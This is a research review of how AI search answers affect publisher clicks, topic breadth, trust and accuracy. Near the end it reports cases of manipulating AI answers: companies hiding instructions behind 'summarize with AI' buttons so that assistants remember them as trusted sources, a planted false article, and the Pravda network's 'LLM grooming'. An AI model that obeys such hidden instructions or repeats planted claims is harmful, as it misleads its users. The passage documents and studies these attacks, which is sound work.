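Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited Americans through Prolific in January 2026 and had them install a Chrome extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks. The software randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 people. For another 374, it removed AI Overviews from the results pages and moved the ranked results up to fill the space. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode for every search. More than 95 percent of people in the first two groups either noticed no change to Google or weren't sure.

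The researchers revised their paper in June 2026, and the marketing news site PPC Land reported the new figures. Google produced an AI Overview for about 41 percent of searches. On those searches, people made an average of 0.37 organic clicks when they could see the Overview and 0.62 when the extension hid it. Organic clicks are clicks on unpaid links to outside websites, including links inside the Overview.

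AI Overviews reduced clicks from 0.62 to 0.37, so websites lose 40 percent of their traffic on these searches. They would gain 68 percent if Google dropped the feature, since hiding the Overviews brought clicks back up to 0.62. The percentages differ because the same 0.25 clicks are measured against different starting points.

In *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal 2026), 73 percent of searches with a visible Overview ended without a click, compared with 54 percent of those with a hidden one. So of every 100 searches that showed an Overview, about 19 ended without a click because of it, and 54 would have done so anyway. Showing Overviews reduced organic clicks by 39.8 percent and increased zero-click searches by 34.5 percent.

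As a check, the first version of the paper, from April, compared the two groups on searches that did not trigger an AI Overview, where the extension had nothing to hide. Both groups made about the same number of clicks (0.63 and 0.66 per search). They also clicked on about as many advertisements and searched about equally often, so people did not make up for the lost clicks by searching more. Over two weeks, those who kept AI Overviews made about 51 organic clicks each, and hiding the Overviews added about 8 on the affected searches. AI Overviews therefore prevented roughly one in eight of the website visits these people would have made from Google.

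The loss of clicks to websites varied with the AI Overview's position and the type of search. When an Overview appeared at the top of the page, the first ranked result received 0.12 clicks per search, compared with 0.23 without it. Overviews lower on the page had no measurable effect, but they made up only about an eighth of all Overviews. Google also decides where to put an Overview, so searches with lower ones may differ in other ways. Clicks clearly fell for informational searches, in which people want to learn something. Agarwal and Sen found no significant change when people were looking for a particular website or wanted to buy something, though those samples were small.

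AI Overviews reduced clicks more for people over 37 and for people who felt comfortable with AI tools. The reduction was 0.28 clicks per search among those who felt comfortable and 0.15 among the others. If more people become comfortable with AI, the average reduction could grow.

In *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) accepted only people who used Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, and who had visited at least 25 websites in the previous 20 days. When they registered the trial, they planned for about 1,500 participants, and 1,065 took part. The extension worked only on desktop computers. Phones show less of the page at once, so an AI Overview could push the ranked results further out of sight.

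### The quality of the lost clicks

Google has argued that websites lose little of value to AI Overviews. Liz Reid, who runs its search business, has said that the Overviews reduce "bounce clicks", visits that people abandon almost immediately. If that fully explained the lost visits, hiding the Overviews would bring back many bounce clicks.

According to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*, the June revision of Agarwal and Sen's study found no evidence that the lost clicks were lower quality. The groups did not differ significantly in how often people went back to the results page, how often a visit ended within ten seconds (about 18 percent in both), or how long people stayed.

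A large difference in quality would probably have been visible. The extra clicks made up about 40 percent of all clicks in the group with hidden Overviews. If they had been twice as likely as other clicks to end within ten seconds, the group's overall rate would have been

0.6 × 18 + 0.4 × 36 ≈ 25 percent

instead of 18. The extra visits could still have been slightly worse, and a visit of several minutes may leave a reader no better informed. But the result does not support the claim that AI Overviews mostly remove visits that nobody wanted.

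After the two weeks, the researchers removed AI Overviews for the people who had been seeing them and restored them for the others. Clicks per search rose in the first group and fell in the second, which makes it less likely that a hidden difference between the groups caused the original result. Sen said in a podcast interview with Eric Seufert, *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, that only about 60 percent of participants still had the extension by then. He also said the effect could shrink if people learn to scroll past AI Overviews, or grow if Google moves closer to AI Mode.

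### People sent to AI Mode

The results for the AI Mode group are harder to interpret because many of its members dropped out. Some uninstalled the extension, and others added one that forced Google to show a plain list of links, which Agarwal and Sen also counted as dropping out. Those who stayed made 0.36 organic clicks per search, compared with 0.53 in the group with unchanged Google. They also rated their satisfaction with Google 1.14 points lower on a five-point scale.

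The dropouts probably distort these two results in different ways. People who disliked AI Mode most had the strongest reason to leave, so the true loss of satisfaction may be greater than 1.14 points. People who like to read an answer without opening anything had a reason to stay, so the experiment may overstate the drop in clicks. Agarwal and Sen also counted a whole AI Mode conversation as one search, which inflates the number of clicks per search. The experiment forced people to use AI Mode for everything, even to find a website's login page. Most people who use AI Mode chose it, and they may well like it better and use it for different questions.

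### Browsing records from Pew's panel

Before this experiment, the best-known figures on clicks came from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) describes the study, which Pew first published in 2025. The study covered the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, including 68,879 different Google searches. About 18 percent of the searches produced an AI Overview.

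People clicked on a search result in 8 percent of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the Overview in 1 percent of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26 percent of visits to pages with an Overview and 16 percent of visits to pages without one.

Pew's researchers do not claim that AI Overviews caused these differences. Google shows Overviews mostly for questions, and some questions need no further reading whether or not an Overview appears. The differences persisted after the researchers adjusted for the length of the search, whether it began with a question word, whether it contained a noun and a verb, and each person's habits. But they could not adjust for how easy a question was to answer. Google called the study's methods flawed and its set of searches skewed.

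In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, the kind of search made little difference to clicks. When Overviews were hidden, searches that would have triggered one led to 0.61 clicks per search, compared with 0.66 for all other searches. A simple comparison of pages with and without Overviews, like Pew's, would therefore have come close to the true effect in this sample. The relative drop in clicks was also similar, at 47 percent in Pew's study and 40 percent in the experiment. Pew's figure is therefore probably close to the true effect, though its researchers could not have known that from their own data.

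The level of clicking differs much more. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, about half of searches without an AI Overview led to a click, compared with Pew's 15 percent. Pew counted every visit to a results page, including repeat visits for the same search, and recorded only what the person did next. It collected the results pages on April 10 and 11, up to six weeks after the searches, so it would not have counted clicks on links that had since disappeared from the results. Pew also treated a session as over when someone left the browser for five seconds, though that person could have been switching to another program to copy down an address.

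The two studies agree that people rarely open cited sources. Agarwal and Sen report that links inside AI Overviews supplied about 8 percent of all clicks. Pew's 1 percent is lower because it is a share of page visits. On pages with an Overview, Pew counted about one click on a cited source for every eight on a search result, so cited sources received roughly a tenth of all clicks. Audits of cited sources therefore describe pages that few users open. Citing a wide range of sources can still affect what the answer says, but it does little to spread readers over more websites.

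Figures from marketing firms call for more caution. PPC Land reports that Seer Interactive tracked 42 client organizations and found that, on searches that bring up AI Overviews, organic clicks per view fell 61 percent and paid clicks fell 68 percent between June 2024 and September 2025. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, hiding the Overviews did not significantly change clicks on ads, although these clicks were too rare to rule out a modest effect. Something besides AI Overviews therefore probably contributed to the declines Seer found, and a comparison over time cannot separate the causes.

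### Search traffic to Wikipedia

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, studied the same problem from a website's side. Google made AI Overviews standard in the United States in May 2024 but did not begin introducing them as standard in the European Union until early 2025. About 40 percent of English Wikipedia's readers are in the United States, while most readers of the German and French editions are in Europe. The researchers could therefore compare search-engine visits to the same articles in different languages from December 2023 to December 2024.

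Their method, difference-in-differences, uses the German edition to estimate what would have happened to the English one without AI Overviews. The average English article received 4,222 visits a month from search engines before May 2024 and 3,559 afterwards. The average for the matching German articles went from 624.5 to 556.8. As a share of the earlier level, this gives

English: 3,559 ÷ 4,222 = 0.843

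German: 556.8 ÷ 624.5 = 0.892

relative change: 0.843 ÷ 0.892 = 0.945

English traffic was therefore about 5.5 percent lower than if it had followed the German trend. The same calculation with 530,873 French articles gives 4.8 percent. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month.

The result depends on the assumption that English and German traffic would have moved in parallel without AI Overviews. This would fail if, for example, English speakers took up ChatGPT faster in 2024 than German speakers did. The researchers could rule out zero effect only if the trends drifted apart by less than 40 percent of the largest monthly shift seen before May in the German comparison, or 35 percent in the French. A comparison with Japanese articles over a shorter period gave a fall of 16.5 percent. All three comparisons show a loss, but its size varies with the comparison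 language.

Wikipedia's 5 percent loss is consistent with the 40 percent in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, because the 40 percent applies only to searches with an AI Overview. The Wikipedia figure averages over all searches, including those from countries and search engines without AI Overviews. If the whole effect came from American readers, their visits from search engines fell by about 13 percent (5.1 ÷ 0.4). Wikipedia may also lose less than other sites because AI Overviews cite it so often.

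AI Overviews may even help some sites. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite Zhang and colleagues, who found that Reddit communities had more comments and more commenters after exposure to AI Overviews. Reddit's pages do not usually rank near the top of Google's results, so a citation in an Overview may bring in people who would not have seen them. For a site that already ranks first, the Overview is mostly an obstacle above its link. The effect on source diversity therefore depends on which sites gain and which lose, which the total number of clicks does not show. Agarwal and Sen suspect that small publishers suffer most, but they had too few participants to test this. Losing visits also affects the incentive to publish.

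### Chatbots within a browsing session

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study by Padilla and colleagues, which found that people who took up chatbots used conventional search less and visited smaller websites less often. If that is right, chatbots would narrow the range of sources people see, even before they look at what the chatbot cites.

*The New Shape of Search* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) cites another large study that followed the same people before and after they adopted a chatbot and found no drop in searching. Iannelli and Ai also explain that such comparisons are difficult because people tend to start using a chatbot when they are busy online for some other reason, such as planning a move, which also increases their searches and page visits. A researcher who compares the weeks before and after could mistake the effects of the move for those of the chatbot.

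Iannelli and Ai therefore asked only where chatbot use falls within a browsing session. They used records from people in the United States and Britain who agreed to let a company monitor their browsing in February 2026. A session ended after 30 minutes without activity. The table compares sessions that included a chatbot, mostly ChatGPT or Gemini, with the same people's sessions that included a conventional search but no chatbot.

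| Where other web pages or searches came in the session | Chatbot sessions | Conventional search sessions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 19.5% |
| Only afterwards | 10.5% | 17.9% |
| Only beforehand | 18.3% | 9.2% |
| Both before and after, or in between | 37.1% | 53.5% |

People usually use a search engine before they open pages, but they more often go to a chatbot afterward. A parent might read two news articles about school phone bans and then ask ChatGPT whether the research they mention is any good. Here the chatbot adds to the sources the parent has already seen. This fits poorly with the idea that a chatbot simply replaces a search engine at the start of every inquiry.

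But a third of chatbot sessions involved no other website. Some were probably requests to rewrite an email or fix code, which would not have led to a website anyway, but the records don't include what people typed. The monitoring software also missed chatbot apps on phones. Iannelli and Ai work for Scrunch AI, a company that sells services related to AI search, and they don't disclose how many people were in the panel. Their results describe only the order of events, so they cannot show that chatbots changed anyone's habits.

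### AI answers in The Washington Post's archive

Clicks and visits show what people open, but not what they learn from an answer on the results page. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to count both in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*. They analyzed an experiment that The Washington Post ran from October 1 to November 7, 2024, before it launched its search tool Ask The Post AI. Software assigned readers to a group the first time they searched on the newspaper's site. Of the 37,561 readers, 26,639 saw the usual ranked list of articles, and the other 10,922 saw the same kind of list below an AI answer that cited up to five articles. Both groups searched the same archive.

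The researchers used a topic model, a program that groups texts by subject, to sort the archive into 58 topics, such as immigration or the Supreme Court. An article could belong partly to several topics. Each article a reader opened and each AI answer that appeared on the reader's screen counted as one unit of reading, divided among its topics. An AI answer's topics were the average of those of the articles it cited. Lee and colleagues used the term "shared information" for the 14 topics that reached the most readers in the group without AI answers.

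They used the version of the effective number that gives rare items more weight, as in the comparison of claims by Wright and colleagues. The last column of the table counts only the articles that readers opened, not the AI answers.

| | Ranked list only | With AI answers, counting answers and articles | With AI answers, counting opened articles only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared information per reader, in units of reading | 0.68 | 1.14 | 0.69 |
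| Readers who encountered shared information | 36.9% | 55.4% | 35.1% |
| Effective number of topics per reader | 4.58 | 5.55 | 4.61 |
| Effective number of topics for the whole group | 44.4 | 46.4 | 45.3 |
| Share of a reader's reading on the ten most popular topics | 40.7% | 36.7% | 38.1% |

The amount of shared information each reader received rose by 69 percent, and reading on the other 44 topics rose by 95 percent. Because total reading grew, readers had more in common and also read more widely. Shared information fell from 50 to 46 percent of each reader's total.

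If this held across the web, it would ease two old worries about media, because people would have more common ground, as Sunstein hoped, and would encounter a wider range of subjects. The results are in the same direction when Lee and colleagues exclude political topics, which matters because the experiment ran through the last weeks of a presidential campaign.

### Counting an answer as reading

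Most of this improvement disappears when counting only the articles readers opened. AI answers supplied 98 percent of the increase in shared information. The breadth of topics in the articles each reader opened was practically the same with and without AI answers. However, readers opened slightly more articles on less popular topics, so the shift away from the ten most popular topics is partly a real change in what they chose to read.

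How much weight to give the AI answers is a matter of judgment. Ignoring them would be wrong, because many people read them. People who saw AI answers spent an average of 167 seconds on search pages, compared with 105 seconds for the others. But Lee and colleagues counted each answer as a full article, although the published totals imply that an answer had fewer than 100 words and an article about 1,200. By their main measure, readers consumed 82 percent more information. Measured in words, the increase was 14 percent, even assuming people read everything on their screens. When the researchers counted an answer as half an article, the gain in the effective number of topics fell from 0.97 to 0.61.

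The way they assigned topics to answers also tends to make answers look broader. If an answer about phone bans cites one article on schools, one on a state budget and one on teenagers' health, the method counts the answer as one-third about each topic, even if it used only the article on schools. An answer with several sources will therefore usually seem to cover more topics than a single article. Huang and colleagues found that AI answers can use their cited pages quite unevenly, so the average of those pages' topics may be a poor guide to what an answer covers.

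Lee and colleagues checked this by running the topic model on the text of the answers. The gain grew to 4.22 topics, perhaps because the model classifies short texts poorly and spreads them over many subjects. With a second topic model, built with 72 topics, the gain was only 0.32. Every version suggests more breadth, but the estimates range from 0.32 to 4.22, so the size of the gain is unclear.

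The evidence that readers became more alike is also mixed. The average similarity between any two readers' topics rose from 0.026 to 0.068, where 1 means identical. But Lee and colleagues scored a pair as zero if either person had no measured reading, and AI answers gave many more people measured reading, which would raise the average by itself. Among pairs in which both people had read something, similarity rose when an article could belong to several topics and fell when it could belong to only one. So more readers encountered the popular topics, but it is uncertain whether those who were already reading became more similar.

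The random assignment also had some flaws. The newspaper did not disclose how its software assigned readers, and the share who got AI answers varied from day to day. The groups differed slightly before their first search; for example, 64 percent of the ranked-list group had entered through the homepage, compared with 60 percent of the AI group. Lee and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for such differences. The software identified browsers rather than people, so someone who used both a phone and a laptop could have been in both groups.

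The experiment cannot show how AI search affects the variety of publishers people read, because it included only one publisher. It also did not measure viewpoints. Two readers who both saw the topic "abortion and reproductive rights" could have read opposing columns, or one could have read a summary that left out one side of the dispute. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an answer can cover many topics and still favor one side.

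### How clicks can fall while topics widen

The two experiments measured different things, so both results can be right. Agarwal and Sen counted visits to outside websites, while Lee and colleagues counted the subjects shown to a reader, whether or not the reader opened anything. In a single search, an AI answer can reduce visits and increase the number of subjects a reader sees. For example, someone who would have opened one article on school phones may instead read a paragraph that also mentions teenagers' sleep, and open nothing.

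The number of searches also matters. Readers at The Washington Post opened fewer articles per search with AI answers, but they searched more often:

ranked list only: 1.75 searches × 1.00 articles per search ≈ 1.75 articles per reader

with AI answers: 2.26 searches × 0.81 articles per search ≈ 1.84 articles per reader

At The Washington Post, the extra searches more than made up for the lost clicks. On Google, people with and without AI Overviews searched about equally often, so fewer clicks per search meant fewer clicks overall. One reason for the difference could be that The Washington Post's readers began searching for things they used to find through its homepage or section pages. The share of searches followed by such browsing fell from 15.5 to 10.8 percent, while the share followed by another search rose from 10.4 to 21.6 percent. Google users had no comparable browsing to replace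 with searches, since almost everybody already starts at Google.

This shift may also explain why reading moved away from the most popular topics. Editors fill a homepage with the main stories of the day, so people who spend less time there and more time searching may read fewer of them. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they did find that readers with AI answers did not ask about less popular subjects, and that the cited articles were not on less popular subjects than the ranked ones.

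Extra searches on the Washington Post's site keep readers with the newspaper, but extra searches on Google keep them on Google, so the benefit for publishers would differ even if every extra Google search came with a broad AI answer. People could therefore learn about more topics from fewer publishers, but neither experiment measured whether that happens.

### Searches that end without a click

Search companies can interpret a zero-click search as a sign that the person found the answer, while publishers see it as a lost reader. The person may also have given up, been interrupted, or believed a wrong answer.

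Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, tried to distinguish successful searches from failed ones at Microsoft. Trained judges watched recordings of entire search sessions and decided whether each search had succeeded. They rated 53.2 percent of the 1,895 searches without a click as successful, and 6.5 percent of the 5,009 searches with a click as unsuccessful. The team deliberately included many difficult sessions, so these are not the rates for ordinary searches. But they show that the absence of a click is weak evidence of whether a search succeeded, and that a click is much better evidence of success.

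In one test of a new ranking at Microsoft, clicks went up while the estimated number of successful searches without a click went down. A team that looked only at clicks would have counted this as a clear improvement. The estimates are not very accurate, though. They come from a program that imitates the judges, and it matched their judgments on 68 percent of searches without a click.

Session endings are just as ambiguous. Pew's panel stopped browsing more often after pages with an AI Overview, but at The Washington Post about 21 percent of searches ended the session whether or not an AI answer appeared. The Post result comes from a randomized experiment, so it is stronger evidence, and it suggests that an AI answer does not by itself make people leave. It may not apply to Google, though, because newspaper readers may have come to spend time on the site, while many Google users want a fact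 and then go back to what they were doing.

At the end of the two weeks, Agarwal and Sen surveyed their participants. People with and without AI Overviews gave Google almost identical ratings for overall satisfaction (about 4 out of 5), the quality of information and the ease of finding it. AI Overviews therefore increased zero-click searches without noticeably changing satisfaction. The survey may have missed small benefits because it asked about Google as a whole, and only 41 percent of searches had an Overview. An improvement of 0.1 points on those searches would have raised the overall rating by only about 0.04. Agarwal told Seufert that people may also have forgotten small conveniences by the time they answered.

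Satisfaction is a poor measure of whether people were well informed. Someone who asks Google when a medicine is safe during pregnancy and gets a wrong but confident reply has no reason to feel dissatisfied. Microsoft's judges had the same problem because they inferred success from what people did on the screen, where a person who reads an incorrect answer and closes the page looks the same as one who reads a correct answer and closes it.

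## Surveys and reported incidents

Surveys can show how many people see AI answers, how much they trust those answers and whether they say they check them, but people forget what they did or overstate how careful they were. News reports about single errors can show how one answer went wrong, but not how often this happens.

### Seeing and reading AI summaries

In August 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,166 American adults how often they came across AI summaries in search results. According to *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026), 77 percent said at least sometimes. The share who said "often" or "extremely often" rose from 45 percent in 2025 to 59 percent. Eddy notes that the summaries may have become more common, that people may notice them more, or both. The answers don't show what share of searches produce a summary. Someone who searches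 twice a week and sees a summary both times might say "often", while someone who sees ten in forty searches a day might say "sometimes".

Fewer people read AI summaries than see them. In a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, 60 percent said yes when asked whether they ever read the AI summaries at the top of search results (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*). That figure includes people who rarely read them. When YouGov surveyed 1,167 American adults in February 2025, 38 percent said they read the summaries in at least half of their searches, and 36 percent said they skipped to the ordinary results.

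Younger people report much more contact with AI summaries. The table combines February 2026 age figures from Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* with results from an August 2025 survey of 5,153 adults, described in Pew's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*.

| What people said | Survey | Under 30 | 65 and over |
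|---|---|---|---|
| They see AI summaries often or extremely often | August 2025 | 62% | 23% |
| They ever read them | February 2026 | 72% | 38% |
| They aren't sure whether they read them | February 2026 | 7% | 14% |
| They find them extremely or very useful (of those who have seen them) | August 2025 | 25% | 12% |

There is no evidence that Google shows older people fewer AI Overviews for the same searches. They may search less, word their searches differently or fail to recognize an AI Overview when they see one.

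No large survey appears to have shown people a summary and asked whether a person or a machine wrote it. The closest figures are the 10 percent of adults who weren't sure whether they read AI summaries and the 9 percent who weren't sure how often they saw them. Both groups include people who don't remember and leave out anyone who is confident but wrong, such as someone who mistakes an AI Overview for a passage from a website and answers "never".

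### Trust in AI answers

Reported trust in AI search varies with how the question is asked. In Pew's August 2025 survey, 53 percent of people who had seen AI summaries had at least some trust in them, but only 6 percent trusted them a lot. Republicans and Democrats gave nearly identical answers. YouGov's 2026 survey asked about AI assistants instead. According to Search Engine Journal's *Only 28% Of Americans Trust AI Search*, 28 percent of Americans who search online trusted information from an assistant, compared with 70 percent for search engines. The British figures were 31 and 77 percent, according to Podcasting Today's *AI becoming part of search but trust remains with traditional engines*. Some respondents may have counted AI Overviews as part of "search engines," so the comparison does not neatly separate AI answers from ranked links.

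The largest survey covers news. Reuters Institute (2026), a research center at the University of Oxford, had YouGov question almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 20 percent trusted news from AI chatbots. Among chatbot users the figure was 44 percent, and among everyone else it was 17 percent. Since about 10 percent of people use chatbots for news each week, the overall figure is roughly

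0.10 × 44 + 0.90 × 17 ≈ 20 percent

The low average therefore mostly reflects people who don't use chatbots for news. People who already trust chatbots may be more willing to try them, or good experiences may build trust. A survey at a single point in time cannot separate the two.

People are also poor judges of what would change their trust. In Ipsos' *Trusted News*, a British study for the BBC, 84 percent said a factual error would greatly affect their trust in an AI summary, but they would have to notice the error first. In the YouGov survey, only 16 percent of people who search with AI said that clear links to sources would do most to increase their trust. Yet in Li and Aral's experiment, links raised trust even when they were broken or invented.

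### Chatbots as a source of news

Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7 to 10 percent worldwide between the 2025 and 2026 Reuters Institute surveys. It was 17 percent in the youngest age group and 5 percent in the oldest. Only 1 percent of people called AI their main source of news. The institute found no growth in the United States, but Haner (2026), in the Pew report *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, found that the share of Americans who get news this way at least sometimes rose from 9 to 15 percent. The two results could both be right, because Pew did its survey in August, after the institute had published its report, and the institute asked about the past week. Of the Americans who ever get news from chatbots, 57 percent said they came across inaccurate information at least sometimes, though they could report only the errors they noticed.

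Search engines still reach far more people with news. Seven in ten Americans get news from them at least sometimes, often to learn more about a story or check whether it is true (Reed 2026, *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News*). Google limits AI Overviews on breaking news, so readers may see AI answers most often when they are trying to understand a story they have already heard about.

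Some people use chatbots to widen their reading. About 35 percent of those who use them for news said they wanted to compile stories from different outlets, and 33 percent wanted translations into their preferred language. A third had asked a chatbot to judge whether a news source was reliable, giving the chatbot influence over which other sources they believe.

These users already follow the news closely. Weekly use was 18 percent among the most intensive news consumers and 7 percent among people who get news once a day. It was also higher on the far left and far right (16 and 15 percent), which the institute attributes to greater interest in news. If AI answers broaden what people read mainly by helping those who would otherwise have opened only one page, most people who now get news from chatbots are not the people they would help most.

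### What people say about checking

*Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* reports the widely repeated finding that, across 27 markets, 4 percent of people always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19 percent from search engines. Most of that gap is because only 9 percent of people in those markets use chatbots for news. Among chatbot users, 42 percent always or often click through, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Chatbot users who click through are also more likely than search users to say they want to verify a story.

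In other surveys, many people also say they click through to sources. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that a third of people in six countries said they consistently clicked on the links in AI search answers, while 28 percent said they rarely or never did. *Survey suggests readers still click on links after reading Google AI Overview* (Tobitt, 2025) describes a poll of 1,000 American adults for a marketing agency, in which 13.3 percent said they clicked on a website every time, 30.5 percent often and only 4.4 percent never. But *Google users are less likely to click on links* (Lieb, 2025) reports that when Pew recorded people's browsing, they clicked on a search result in only 8 percent of visits to pages with an AI summary. Someone who clicks at that rate could honestly answer "sometimes", but the 44 percent who chose "often" or "every time" are harder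 to believe.

In the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026), Amy Ross Arguedas, a co-author of the news survey, warned that people may misremember what they did or give the answer that sounds better. Comparisons between products within one survey are more reliable than the percentages themselves, provided that people exaggerate equally about each product. Surveys and browsing records agree on the order in which people use different tools. In YouGov's survey, 16 percent of people who search with AI called it their starting point, while 32 percent turned to it after trying other sources. Iannelli and Ai saw the same pattern in recorded browsing sessions.

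### Two answers that got the facts wrong

On June 12, 2025, an Air India Boeing 787 crashed after taking off from Ahmedabad. Ars Technica, a technology news site, found that Google's AI Overviews for similar searches sometimes called the aircraft an Airbus and sometimes correctly called it a Boeing. The site suspected that the error came from articles that mentioned Airbus as Boeing's main competitor. Google removed the answer. A person scanning ten headlines would probably have seen "Boeing" several times, but someone who got the wrong Overview had no sign that other people were getting a different answer.

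In the second case, Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview that falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. According to the company's complaint, the answer linked to several pages, but none of them made the claim. The attorney general had sued other solar companies, so the model may have combined facts about them with facts about Wolf River.

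According to The Decoder, an AI news site, Google has argued in a legal dispute over its AI Overviews that people can check the sources themselves. Checking would have exposed the Wolf River error. But a customer comparing installers has little reason to investigate a firm they think the state is suing, and may call the next one instead.

Both errors were reported because somebody knew the truth and had a reason to complain. An error about an obscure subject, such as a minor medieval bishop, would probably go unreported, so the cases that reach the news overrepresent prominent subjects and companies that complain.

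### Planted content

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain described planting a false claim in AI answers. He published an article on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, put himself first, and cited a nonexistent championship. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating the claim, though Anthropic's Claude did not. Nobody else had written about the subject, so his page had no competition. Researchers call a topic on which searches find little reliable material a data void. A conventional list of search results would also have shown the article, but with its author's name.

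The Pravda network is the best-known attempt to do something similar for political ends. It consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media channels in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a research group that studies disinformation, estimated that the network publishes more than 3 million articles a year. Because the sites are awkward to use and attract few readers, the group suggested that they were meant for the software that collects text for AI systems. It called the practice LLM (large language model) grooming.

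Researchers disagree about how often the Pravda network's material reaches users. In early 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, and reported that 33 percent of answers repeated them. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots and found that 5 percent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to a Pravda site.

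The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. NewsGuard put each story to the chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the story was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. Two thirds of its prompts therefore leaned toward the false story, which is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses but a poor way to estimate what ordinary users see. Alyukov and colleagues found references to the network mostly on narrow topics that reliable outlets had barely covered, and concluded that data voids explained the references better than successful grooming did.

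The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism, found in *Talking Points* (2025) that about 18 percent of chatbot answers on the war in Ukraine cited sources linked to the Russian state. The rate was about a tenth for neutral questions and about a quarter for the most manipulative ones. The difference suggests that people who already lean toward the Kremlin's account are more likely to receive its sources. The count covers state media in general, so it doesn't show how successful the Pravda network itself is. An answer may also cite a Pravda page to correct it, so a citation is not necessarily an endorsement.

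The remedy depends on how planted articles affect a model's answers. If they work by entering its training data, their effects could last until the company trains a new model. If they work through search, the company can exclude the sites at once, and newspapers can fill a data void by covering the false story.

### Marketing aimed at AI answers

Companies also try to get AI systems to repeat what they publish. Marketers call this generative engine optimization (GEO), after search engine optimization, the older practice of raising a page's position in ranked results. They rewrite pages so that a model can easily extract and cite the claims, and they try to get brands mentioned on other sites that AI systems tend to use.

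*GEO* (Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues, 2024) tested whether rewriting a page gives it more space in an AI answer. The best methods raised a page's visibility by up to 40 percent, measured by how much of the answer cited the page and how early. One method made pages ranked fifth much more visible and pages ranked first less visible, which suggests that rewriting could help small publishers. But the researchers gave the model pages that a search had already found, so the experiment did not test whether rewriting helps a page get found.

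Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) found in *C-SEO Bench* that most methods of optimizing content for AI search were largely ineffective. Moving a page higher in the list of sources given to the model worked better, and the benefits of optimization shrank as more competitors adopted it. Grossman and colleagues call the effectiveness of generative engine optimization contested. They also found that AI Overviews often change sources between two runs of the same query, which makes success hard to measure because a brand may disappear from the results without anyone having changed a page.

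In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that 31 companies had put hidden instructions behind website buttons that offered to summarize a page with AI. The instructions were meant to make the user's assistant remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft did not report how often this worked. If it did work, the company could gain an advantage in that person's later searches, and an audit that uses a clean browser would not detect it.

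## What outsiders can check and what rules require

An investigator needs the records behind a particular AI answer to find out why it was slanted or false, but the company never releases some of those records.

### The records behind one answer

Suppose a parent complains that an AI answer gave her only the case for banning phones in schools. A full reconstruction would need:

- her question, the earlier conversation and the company's instructions to the model
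- the model's decision to search or to answer from memory
- the queries it wrote
- the results that came back, in order
- the pages it opened
- the passages it used
- the finished answer with its links

These records would narrow down the cause. If the queries covered only the benefits of a ban, the slant began with the query rewriting. If the queries were neutral but nine of ten results favored a ban, the search engine is the more likely cause. If the results were balanced, the model either picked one-sided passages or wrote a one-sided answer from balanced ones.

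The table shows who can get which records. Its last column covers researchers whom a national regulator has approved to request internal data under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms and search engines.

| Product | User | Programmer | Approved researcher in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode | Question, answer and links | Copies of finished results pages, through services like SerpApi | Can request data now |
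| ChatGPT | Question, answer and links, plus queries and search results in a data export | Queries, results, answer and links from OpenAI's models | Can request data from January 2027 |
| Claude and Grok | Same as ChatGPT | Same, from Anthropic's and xAI's models | The EU's 2026 decision on ChatGPT does not cover them |
| DeepSeek | Same as ChatGPT, but without the text of the queries | Same, from DeepSeek's models | Same as Claude and Grok |

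The chatbot entries come from data that Amani and colleagues obtained through donated exports and the companies' APIs. The data did not show which passages the model used or why it searched. Programmers can also see the queries that Google's Gemini model generates, but Gemini is a poor proxy for AI Overviews, which cite publishers that Gemini never does. So outsiders can inspect the rewritten queries of most chatbots, one user at a time, but not those behind AI Overviews, which far more people see.

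Other researchers cannot easily recheck the donated records either. Amani and colleagues cannot release the conversations, so they published their code with mock data. They describe existing public collections as unsuitable for this purpose. Some cover only ChatGPT, one consists mostly of conversations with open models on sites where people compare chatbots, and another contains only conversations that users chose to share. A second team would therefore have to recruit its own donors.

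In June 2026, Google began testing reports that show website owners how often their pages appear in its AI features, and in which countries, according to InternetUA's *Британія першою надала видавцям право вийти з ШІ-пошуку Google* (2026). A gardening magazine could learn that an AI Overview had used its article on clover, but not whether the answer presented the article's argument fairly.

### How the audit methods compare

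| Method | Personalization | Location | Match with the real product | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
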